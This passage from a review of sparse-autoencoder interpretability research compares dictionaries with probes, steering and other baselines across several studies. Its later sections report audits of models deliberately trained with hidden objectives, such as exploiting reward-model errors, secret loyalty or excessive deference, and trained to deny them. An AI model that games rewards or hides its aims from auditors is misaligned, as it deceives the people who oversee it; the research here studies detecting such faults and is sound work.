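gives the same output as $F$ on every natural prompt but responds differently to a push along $\zeta$. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are always equal on natural prompts, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3), and the output is the second number. With $\zeta = (1, -1)$, the formula gives a model whose output is the first number. Nobody could tell the two models apart by watching them on natural prompts, and a probe on the first number would predict the output perfectly in both. But adding 1 to the first number changes the output by 0 in one model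 and by 1 in the other. Multiplying $\zeta$ by 10 or −10 gives other models that fit the same data, in which the effect is 10 or −10. Correlations and probe weights therefore can't establish the size of the effect, or even its sign.

Researchers who have the model can avoid this limit by using its gradient, as Templeton and colleagues did when they ranked latents by influence on the output. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change to the activation gives the first-order effect, the effect a small change would have. This takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a probe's prediction on four model-dictionary pairs.

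| Model | Size of the probe's estimate relative to the first-order effect (median) | Gradient matched the sign of the ablation effect | Probe matched the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 22 times | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 31 times | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | About 36 times | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 31 times | 97% | 35% |

The overestimate was worse when the researchers picked latents for their large probe weights. Those weights were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the model's measured response to slight steering. The gradient estimate matched that response almost exactly.

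The probe predicted the sign of the effect correctly less than half the time, but this understates how well probes work. The probe read only the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect but a probe prediction at or near zero, mostly because they were never active on that token. The sign comparison counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem, but they still overestimated the effects overall.

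The choice of score also affects which latents a team picks. The gradient estimate ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the probe weight. For every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight. Their effects were larger on average than those of sets chosen by importance score in only three of the four models.

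Gradients are reliable only for modest changes. When the researchers steered latents to their highest recorded activations, the gradient estimate had the right sign for nearly all of them. At five times that level, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most latents. Templeton and colleagues steered some of Claude's latents at five to ten times their maximum, so gradients would probably have predicted those results poorly. The gradient study covers only one layer per model and eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

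### What counts as confirmation

A large gradient estimate makes a latent a better candidate, but confirming it requires intervening in the original model, at the strength the claim is about, and measuring an outcome that the set-up doesn't guarantee. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

Replacing one concept with another is more informative than suppressing it, because damage to a model is unlikely to cause the specific wrong answer that the hypothesis predicts. In the Dallas example, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and inserted California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless the state is a step in the computation.

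Researchers should fix the layer and strength in advance and compare the result with equally strong interventions on random latents. If a mechanism responds only to extreme values, they should report that. For example, changing Claude's task from finding an opposite to finding a synonym took about four to six times the normal activation of the synonym latents. This showed that the model can use those latents, but not that they normally have such a strong effect on their own.

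The next step is to test the intervention on new prompts, chosen before anyone sees how it affects them, and to count every failure. The 70% success rate on 25 poems is more useful than the rabbit couplet alone because it shows that the intervention fails almost a third of the time. Some of the new prompts should be ones where the hypothesis predicts no change, since an intervention that changes every answer doesn't show that the mechanism has a specific role. The claim also depends on which prompts were tested. One couplet shows that the mechanism can operate, a random sample of poems shows how often it can control Claude 3.5 Haiku's writing, and the results on Qwen show that other models may rhyme differently.

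A failed intervention doesn't by itself refute a hypothesis, because other components may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, or the researchers may have changed only some of the latents involved. A refutation is most convincing when the hypothesis implies a specific new output and the model gives a different one, as when it answered 91 where the explanation required 92.

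## Dictionaries trained for a chosen task or concept

Researchers can also specify part of what a dictionary should learn before they train it, and training determines the rest. The variants differ in how much the researchers specify.

| What the researchers supply | What training still decides |
|---|---|
| Text from one domain | Every latent |
| A task or output that the dictionary must preserve | Every latent, within the limits of that task |
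| Pairs of texts that differ in ways nobody has named | Which differences get a latent |
| Labels for some concepts | The remaining latents |
| Labels for every concept | Only the direction for each concept |

Training a dictionary for a chosen task or concept is meant to combine the focus of a targeted test with an open-ended search's chance of finding something unexpected. But choosing a target also affects what the dictionary leaves out, so it could miss the unexpected features that open-ended search is supposed to find.

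### Text from one domain

The simplest way to focus a dictionary on a task or concept is to choose its training text. By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the concept appears only in a domain that makes up a thousandth of the text, it appears once per million tokens there, so a dictionary trained only on that domain would need about a million live latents.

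*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses this approach for rare concepts. Researchers start with a small seed set, such as examples of toxic text, and retrieve similar passages from the model's pretraining text. They then continue training a general dictionary on those passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit specialised sampling, together with a change to the loss called tilted risk, with improving access to rare concepts. Tilted risk gives more weight to examples that the dictionary rebuilds badly. In its usual form it replaces the average loss over $N$ examples with

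$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_n}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on example $n$ and $t$ sets how strongly the worst examples count. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, their average is 3, but the tilted value with $t = 1$ is 7.6. The dictionary then has a strong reason to improve on the fourth example. That example may contain a rare concept, but it may also be garbled text.

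In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should replace general dictionaries with specialised ones. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of dictionaries for the same models that covers general text. At every sparsity level, the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations. Replacing a model's activations with the medical dictionaries' reconstructions also degraded its predictions less than using GemmaScope's.

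The medical dictionaries also produced different labels. The paper's examples include "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in auditory system", while its examples from GemmaScope include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The researchers report higher label scores for the medical latents overall, but the listed examples score about the same, at 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical latents and 0.91 to 0.99 for the others. In these examples, the medical labels are about as accurate as the others but more useful to someone studying medicine.

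Part of the gain may come from the data. About 94% of the examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and the researchers put all the examples into a uniform format, which is easier to reconstruct than varied text. A general dictionary trained further on the same questions would be a stronger baseline.

The researchers also conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. To test for missed features, they fitted a linear map that predicts a dictionary's error from the original activation. The map predicted less of the error for the medical dictionaries, so those had missed fewer linear features. But by the paper's measure, more of the activation's variance remained unexplained after they added this linear correction. The medical dictionaries may therefore contain nearly all the linear features, but the evidence doesn't show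 that they contain every feature the domain requires.

A specialised dictionary does not cover concepts outside its training text. For example, exam questions contain few conversations with patients, so a dictionary trained on them would probably have no latent for flattering a patient, even if a hospital's chatbot did this every day.

### A task in the loss

Choosing the text doesn't change the standard loss, which rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the rebuilt details matter to the model. Researchers can instead compare the model's output before and after they insert the reconstruction. If $p$ is the original probability of each next token and $\hat{p}$ the probability after the insertion, the loss becomes

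$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{tokens}} p \log\frac{p}{\hat{p}} + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Suppose the model originally gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A reconstruction that changes these to 0.88 and 0.12 has a first term of 0.002, whereas one that changes them to 0.6 and 0.4 has a first term of 0.23. This term doesn't depend on the size of the error in the activation, so training should favour small signals that affect the output. As with a learned patch, the risk is that the dictionary may find directions that produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

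A dictionary's training loss can also reward success on a task the researchers choose. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained dictionaries on text embeddings to find medical documents that answer a query. They added a contrastive loss, which is low when a query's latents resemble those of its relevant document more than those of other documents. They tested three embedding models on six medical datasets. On text like the training data, searching with the latents worked better than searching with the original dense embeddings. Both did worse on other medical collections, but the latents' performance fell less, especially on collections very different from the training text.

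This improves retrieval but doesn't show how the original embedding model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this distinction about dictionaries built for tasks such as topic modelling. They also describe two studies that change language information in opposite ways. LangSAE removes it from embeddings so that a query can find documents in other languages, while the other study strengthens it to control which language a model writes in. A loss that rewards search across languages would therefore favour dropping a dictionary's latent for "text in French".

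### Labels for some of the latents

Some methods learn from examples that differ in some way, without needing a label for the difference. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes the sparse shift autoencoder, a method by Joshi and colleagues that learns from pairs of texts. It tries to explain the difference between the two texts' activations as a change in only a few concepts. In the flattery example, a team could pair two conversations about the same essay without saying what distinguishes them. Whatever the two share mostly cancels when the activations are subtracted, so the dictionary doesn't use latents on it. But if the writer's age never differs within a pair, the dictionary can't learn a latent for it.

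Other methods need only a list of words. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) works on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. It compares each image with short captions such as "This is a picture of a dog" and labels the image with the closest words. A second version uses human labels, and a third uses none. The third version groups the latents during training and rebuilds each image's embedding from only the strongest few groups.

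Researchers who have labelled text can reserve latents for the labelled concepts. Suppose each example has one label, $c$, from a set of concepts $R$, and each concept in $R$ has its own latent. A minimal loss would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \notin R} f_i - \mu \log \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{f_j}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which all the latents can help to reduce. The second is a sparsity penalty on the free latents, with weight $\lambda$. The third, with weight $\mu$, is small when the latent for the right concept is more active than the other reserved ones. Suppose there are three concepts and the label is French. If the French latent has activation 3 and the other two have 0, the third term is about $0.1\mu$. It rises to about $1.1\mu$ if all three are inactive, and to about $3.1\mu$ if one of the wrong latents has activation 3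 and the other two have 0.

This loss allows a free latent to represent French as well. A team that ablated the reserved latent might then see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. *AlignSAE* (2025) adds two losses to its own version of the third term, partly to prevent this. An invariance loss keeps the reserved latent from responding to irrelevant variation and removes correlations between it and the free latents. A sufficiency loss trains a small classifier to answer questions about the concept using only the reserved latents. *AlignSAE* applies all three after ordinary training, modelled on how developers pretrain a language model and then adjust its behaviour.

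Researchers know which latent to look at, so they don't have to search for it or trust an automatic label. But this requires labelled examples, which would also be enough to train a linear probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries with probes that have the same information. By that standard, a reserved latent is worth having only if it controls the model more precisely than a probe's direction, or if the free latents are also useful.

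### Labels for every concept

Researchers can also label every concept and keep no free latents. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to set a standard for judging ordinary dictionaries. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name of the person receiving the object, the giver's name, and which of the two came first. Each value of each attribute got its own vector. For example, the vector for Mary as the receiver is the average activation on prompts where Mary receives the object, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the three vectors that match a prompt to the overall average gives a reconstruction of the prompt's activation.

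This works when the attributes vary independently, as they did in the researchers' generated prompts. If Mary usually came first when she was the receiver, her vector would also contain part of the vector for "receiver comes first". For such cases, the researchers recommend fitting all the vectors together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big\|(h_k - \bar{h}) - \sum_i u_{i,\,v_i(k)}\Big\|^2$$

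Here $h_k$ is the activation on prompt $k$, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, $v_i(k)$ is the value of attribute $i$ in that prompt, and $u_{i,v}$ is the vector for value $v$ of attribute $i$. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because each prompt uses exactly three vectors.

The researchers computed these vectors from 20,000 prompts for all 26 heads in the circuit. To change the receiver from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They checked whether the model predicted the same next token as it did when they patched in the activation from a prompt where Mary was the receiver. In the first version of the study (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), the two predictions matched more than 80% of the time. The check revealed little about the giver's name, because the model often predicted the same token when they left the activation unchanged.

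Ordinary dictionaries got a lenient version of this test. For each prompt, a search picked a few latents to remove and a few to add, whatever their labels, to bring the result as close as possible to the target activation, so a dictionary could succeed without having one latent per name. But a dictionary with a separate latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order could also pass by swapping one latent, which would replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

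| Dictionary | Training text | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Task prompts, with labels | Good control by swapping one vector |
| Gated or TopK | Task prompts | Competitive with the supervised dictionary when changing two latents |
| L1 | Task prompts | Markedly worse, and changing four or six latents helped only slightly |
| L1, with directions fixed at random | Task prompts | Much worse than ordinary L1 training |
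| L1 | Web text | Often needed 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect |

A gated dictionary decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. The 2024 version tested only L1 dictionaries, which fell short of the supervised one. The 2025 version added the gated and TopK results, which showed that a better training method closed most of the gap for dictionaries trained on the task. The dictionaries trained on web text did no better than the ones with random directions, but the researchers hadn't tuned the web-text dictionaries thoroughly, and up to 90% of the latents in some of them were dead. In a separate test on a small model trained on children's stories, TopK dictionaries trained on its pretraining data also failed to match the supervised vectors, even when the researchers changed eight latents.

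The supervised dictionary depends on a good list of attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already worked out. When they tried another list that seemed natural (the first, second and third names in the sentence), the reconstructions were poor. The method can therefore be used to reject a bad hypothesis but not to find a better one. The researchers acknowledge that finding the attributes for a new task may take a lot of work.

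### Whether the free latents find anything unexpected

None of these studies shows a partly directed dictionary discovering an important concept that its designers hadn't foreseen, but few looked for one. In *AlignSAE*, for instance, the free latents are meant to preserve reconstruction quality. The medical labels that O'Neill and colleagues list wouldn't surprise a doctor, though researchers usually pick examples that readers will recognise.

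Wang and colleagues had found that the name movers avoid the repeated name. The supervised dictionary's vectors showed that one name mover in a late layer also attends less to the receiver's name, and seems to choose between the two names by their order alone. The signal that causes this comes from the other two name movers, one layer earlier. Supervised dictionaries can therefore lead to new findings about how their labeled concepts interact, but not to new concepts.

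In the ordinary dictionaries, researchers found a latent that was active when the receiver's name began with E. On web text, it was active just before other words beginning with E. Their list of possible labels covered names, positions and gender, but not initial letters. The automatic scoring could only match latents to that list, so without someone reading web text, they might have recorded this latent as one for a group of names. A team can train its dictionary without labels and still restrict what it finds through its list of possible descriptions.

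Each way of directing a dictionary's training reintroduces the blind spot in a different place. A specialised dictionary can find unexpected concepts within its domain but will miss faults that appear elsewhere. A dictionary trained on retrieved text will miss forms of a problem that don't resemble the seed examples. In a semi-supervised dictionary, the loss that keeps free latents uncorrelated with reserved ones can do the most damage. If the chatbot flatters users because it infers that they are children, a free latent for "the writer is a child" will be active mostly alongside the reserved latent for flattery, so the loss would discourage the latent that explains the behaviour.

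The best evidence that labels can help a search is that ordinary dictionaries missed information the model uses. One name mover's activations contain both the receiver's and the giver's names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. In the best case, ordinary dictionaries trained on the task had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the receivers' names but only 10% of the givers' names. Larger dictionaries and different sparsity penalties didn't help. The receivers' vectors were slightly longer, so they mattered more to the reconstruction. As the researchers used the supervised dictionary to shrink those vectors, the ordinary dictionaries found more of the givers' names.

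To look for unknown concepts with the same method, a team could label the strong concepts it knows about, subtract them from the activations, and train an ordinary dictionary on what is left. The experiment shows this can reveal a weaker signal, though the researchers already knew what that signal was. Subtraction can remove too much. If the chatbot flatters children more than adults, the average difference between flattering and fair replies will include part of the direction for "the writer is a child", so subtracting it would weaken the signal the team hopes to find. Fitting the two concepts together would separate them, but only if someone had thought to label the writer's age.

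## Both approaches compared on the same tasks

A few teams have given a dictionary and a simpler method the same task and compared the scores, whereas most of the studies described so far used one approach and judged it by its own standards. The shared tasks usually start from a concept that someone has already named, because researchers then know the right answers.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

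In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help recognise prompts in which a user wants help doing harm, including prompts that hide this behind a jailbreak. This task matters outside interpretability.

The team expected an ordinary linear probe to do well on prompts like those it was trained on, but thought a probe limited to a few latents might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that uses the whole activation can learn incidental patterns in the training prompts, such as their punctuation, while a few latents might capture only the concepts that matter, such as danger or violence.

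The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words, so that some prompts looked harmful but weren't. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from the training set.

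The linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat text closed only about half of the gap.

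The team then trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information about harmful intent.

The team could not tell why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, or the dictionary may have lacked the right latents. The dictionary may also have had equally good latents for misleading cues and real ones, in which case a probe on a few latents would be no more likely to use the real cues than the misleading ones. This last possibility undermines the reasoning behind the test, and the team said afterwards that it was no longer sure even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe here.

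The dictionary did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team made the formatting of the two sets uniform before the comparison, and the linear probe benefited from this correction too.

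Smith and colleagues decided to work less on improving SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They said this one result would not have been enough to justify the decision, and gave other reasons, including similar failures by other teams and known flaws such as absorption. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating odd behaviour, and turned to studying model diffing, models trained to deceive, and models that write out their reasoning.

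### 113 datasets and a stronger rival

A single task could have been a bad fit for dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tried 113 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Its results agree with DeepMind's, but Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

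For each latent $i$, the researchers measured how much its average activation differed between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts:

$$d_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_i^{\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{no}}\,\right|$$

One approach was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. It was compared with five standard classifiers that used the whole activation.

A fair comparison requires choosing a method before seeing its test score. The researchers imagined someone who trains every available method, picks the one with the best validation score, and uses it on the test data. They asked whether this person does better when SAE probes are among the options. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.92, so the person picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.86 on the test data and logistic regression would have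 scored 0.88, adding the SAE probe to the options has lowered the person's test score by 0.02.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Picked for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss on average |
| Few examples | As few as 2 | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | "Yes" texts made up 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
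| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Changed text | Translations, altered names and harder versions of eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent for the phrase "living room" detected it in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

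These results conflicted with earlier work at Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on biology-related text. They had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this method on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that learns how much weight to give each token to the competing methods. Much of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with other probes that used a single token.

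The researchers had published more favourable findings a few months earlier, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative". Newer dictionary designs didn't clearly help either. Scores rose slightly over the eight designs released in 2023 and 2024, but they varied much more between individual dictionaries.

The researchers point out that even a list of a model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, since a linear probe already does well with enough labelled examples. The study therefore doesn't show that dictionaries fail to find real concepts.

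### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Its 500 concepts came from the published labels of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

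In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that is fluent and on topic but never mentions the concept gets 0, though its ordinary average would be 1.33. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

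| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| The latent that carries the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
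| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Every concept was the label of one of the dictionary's latents, which should have favoured the dictionary, but many of the labels were poor. When the researchers instead picked latents using the same 144 examples as the other methods, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from the labels rather than the latents. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels, saying they tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection scores are weak evidence of understanding, because counting words did about as well as the best latent.

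The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a probe's weights poorly predict the effect of changing an activation.

Prompting won the steering test by a wide margin, which matters to anyone who only wants to control a model. But prompting a model to mention baseball doesn't show how it represents baseball, so for research on internals it is fairer to compare the labelled latents with other directions. Difference in means beat the labelled latent for 59% of concepts, a much smaller advantage than prompting had.

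### The reply of 2026

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated dictionaries. They replaced the automatic labels with human ones, taken from the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports question. They measured how well each latent's activity on a post predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than about 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

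On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 and labelled latents scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in that model. Prompting still did better. The researchers tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a layer and four forums they had left out, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to overfitting.

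They suggest that they scored higher than AxBench because it used a single steering strength for every latent, while they chose one for each. But AxBench also describes choosing a strength for each concept. When they steered with 100 random latents under the old labels, using the same procedure as for their selected latents, their scores were low and close to AxBench's. The gain therefore more likely came from choosing and describing latents better.

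The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on AxBench's own concepts, and didn't run it on their tags. Prompting scored higher on their tags than in AxBench, possibly because the tags were easier to understand, so LoRA might have scored higher too. They also didn't compute a difference in means from the same tagged posts, which would have been the natural comparison.

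The two studies also choose concepts differently. AxBench starts with a named concept and looks for a latent that matches it, while the reply counts only the concepts that the dictionary's latents match best. Together they suggest that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but that someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't rely on finding a good one. Finding the good latents also required labelled text, as a targeted method does.

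### Four teams and a hidden objective

All of these tests started from a known concept, but a blind audit doesn't. For the 2025 audit that Amodei praised, Anthropic trained the model that recommended chocolate for soup to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

In training, the model first learned about errors that reward models make when they score replies, then learned to exploit some of them. In tests, it also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The teams knew neither this aim nor how the model had been trained.

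Three teams, which could examine the model's internals and training data, found the objective. Their methods included analysing the data, trying to provoke odd behaviour, and searching with SAEs. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The result shows that access matters but not which kind, because the fourth team lacked both the internals and the data, and the successful teams could combine the dictionary with other methods. A later, unblinded study of eight techniques gave a better idea of what the SAE added. According to Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the audit, semantic search turned out to be a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages in the training data that are close in meaning to a query, without using anything from inside the audited model. Marks concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability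 more easily than he had realised.

This audit may have been unusually favourable to reading the training data, because of the suspicious documents that Nanda's team pointed out. A fault that arises by accident might leave no such documents. An auditor may also lack access to the training data, and an SAE might then be one of the few remaining options.

Four teams are also too few to compare tools. If a dictionary raised a team's chance of success from 50% to 75%, an experiment would need about 58 teams with the dictionary and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. No laboratory will recruit that many expert teams, so a proper comparison has to use AI agents as auditors and more than one faulty model. Other researchers can now repeat the exercise using the open version of the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released with *Open Source Replication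 of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test on this larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to their behaviour when asked. The researchers varied how they planted the behaviours and how they trained the models to deny them.

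An AI agent then investigates each model, and researchers can vary its tools to estimate how much each one contributes to its success. *AuditBench* covers tools that change how the agent prompts the model, such as writing the first words of the model's reply, and scaffolded versions of them. It also covers tools that read or change the model's internals, including SAEs and steering vectors. None of these tools involves reading the training data, which had been a strong alternative to the SAE in the 2025 audit.

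Some tools did well when the researchers tested them alone but lost their advantage when the agent used them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, the agent limited the results more than the tools did, and the ranking of the tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Any single verdict on dictionaries is therefore doubtful, because a tool that does best on models with one kind of planted fault may do poorly on models with another, and nobody knows which kind is most like faults that arise naturally. An agent may also be worse than an experienced person at following up a vague clue, such as a list of imprecisely labeled latents, so a tool that adds little here might still help a human auditor.

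The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a mixed result. The dictionary revealed a change that nobody had asked about, but steering the model with the dictionary's latents worked no better than steering with vectors made by simple subtraction.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing tasks that take a concept as input, such as detection and steering, from tasks that produce one as output, such as generating hypotheses. They argue that dictionaries are weak when someone has already named the concept and strong when the method has to find it. The June 2025 version of the paper was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

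They explain the detection failures by arguing that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that a probe on latents is close to a linear probe with extra restrictions, so it starts at a disadvantage. The argument about information is sound but doesn't settle the question, because a method that discards information can still generalise better if it loses mostly noise. Smith and colleagues had hoped for this, but their experiment showed that their dictionary had lost something useful.

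The ICML 2026 version of the paper makes a slightly weaker claim. Peng and colleagues dropped the second half of the title and changed "cleanly separates" to "separates" in the abstract's statement that the distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. The change was sensible, because there are exceptions on both sides.

| | The dictionary did better | A simpler method did as well or better |
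|---|---|---|
| Someone named the concept first | Stopping a model from writing regular expressions, with little labelled data | Harmful intent, the 113 datasets, AxBench |
| The method had to find the concept | Hypotheses about headlines and speeches | Faults in two datasets, the planted objective |

Kantamneni and colleagues cite the study in which Karvonen and colleagues ablated latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Smith and colleagues consider this a narrow case because the concept is simple enough for a dictionary to capture easily. The reply to AxBench may also belong in the top left of the table, but only for the concepts the dictionary handled best.

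The dataset faults are a more serious exception, because finding them is a discovery task. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent which seemed to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels and was often right. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on a quarter of them. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels flagged similar sentences, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled examples.

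In the second dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. The researchers learned of the shortcut from the latent, but they could have found it without a dictionary, because their logistic regression was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

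Training a probe for a known feature and then checking what else it responds to is therefore a simple alternative to unsupervised feature discovery, one that the known/unknown distinction overlooks. Kantamneni and colleagues think a dictionary may still have an advantage when there are several shortcuts, because a single probe mixes them together while a dictionary might give each its own latent. They didn't test this, but a team could plant five shortcuts in a dataset and count how many each method reveals.

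### Whether discovery has had fair rivals

The most important baseline is a language model that reads the same data, because it takes little work to set up. Both HypotheSAEs and the searches by Jiang and colleagues did better than this baseline, but it could have been stronger. A newer model that can read more text at once or run its own statistical tests would be harder to beat, so the comparisons would need repeating with each generation of models.

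Nobody tried a second method for some other discoveries, including Lindsey and colleagues' findings on couplets and addition, which Peng and colleagues count among the positive results. A language model asked how a writer might compose a rhyming couplet would probably suggest choosing the rhyme first, and researchers could then have tested that idea with simple steering. They might still have missed the newline token where the model seems to choose the rhyme. The dictionary therefore probably did contribute something, and a comparison would show how much.

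Peng and colleagues also cite Tjuatja and Neubig, who used a dictionary to describe how two language models differ. They found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would have thought to test for that. A fair baseline for the dictionary would be to list the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ most and have a language model look for patterns.

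Peng and colleagues applied their rule to published studies whose results they already knew, although researchers can apply it before anyone sees the results. The word "unknown" is also ambiguous, because many tasks are only partly unknown. An auditor who searches for "any sign of deception" has named a concept but doesn't know what form it will take. In the grammar dataset, the researchers knew the concept but not that the labels were wrong.

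The thesis would be easier to test if its supporters sorted a set of new tasks by the rule, published the list as predictions, and only then ran dictionaries and strong competing methods on each task. Until someone does this, the evidence better supports the narrower claim that dictionaries have done best where they had the least competition from other methods. Smith and colleagues, who kept SAEs for exploring and debugging, reached a similar practical conclusion by a different route, though Nanda wasn't certain whether discovery should be the field's main focus.

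### Nanda and Marks on what the probing tests show

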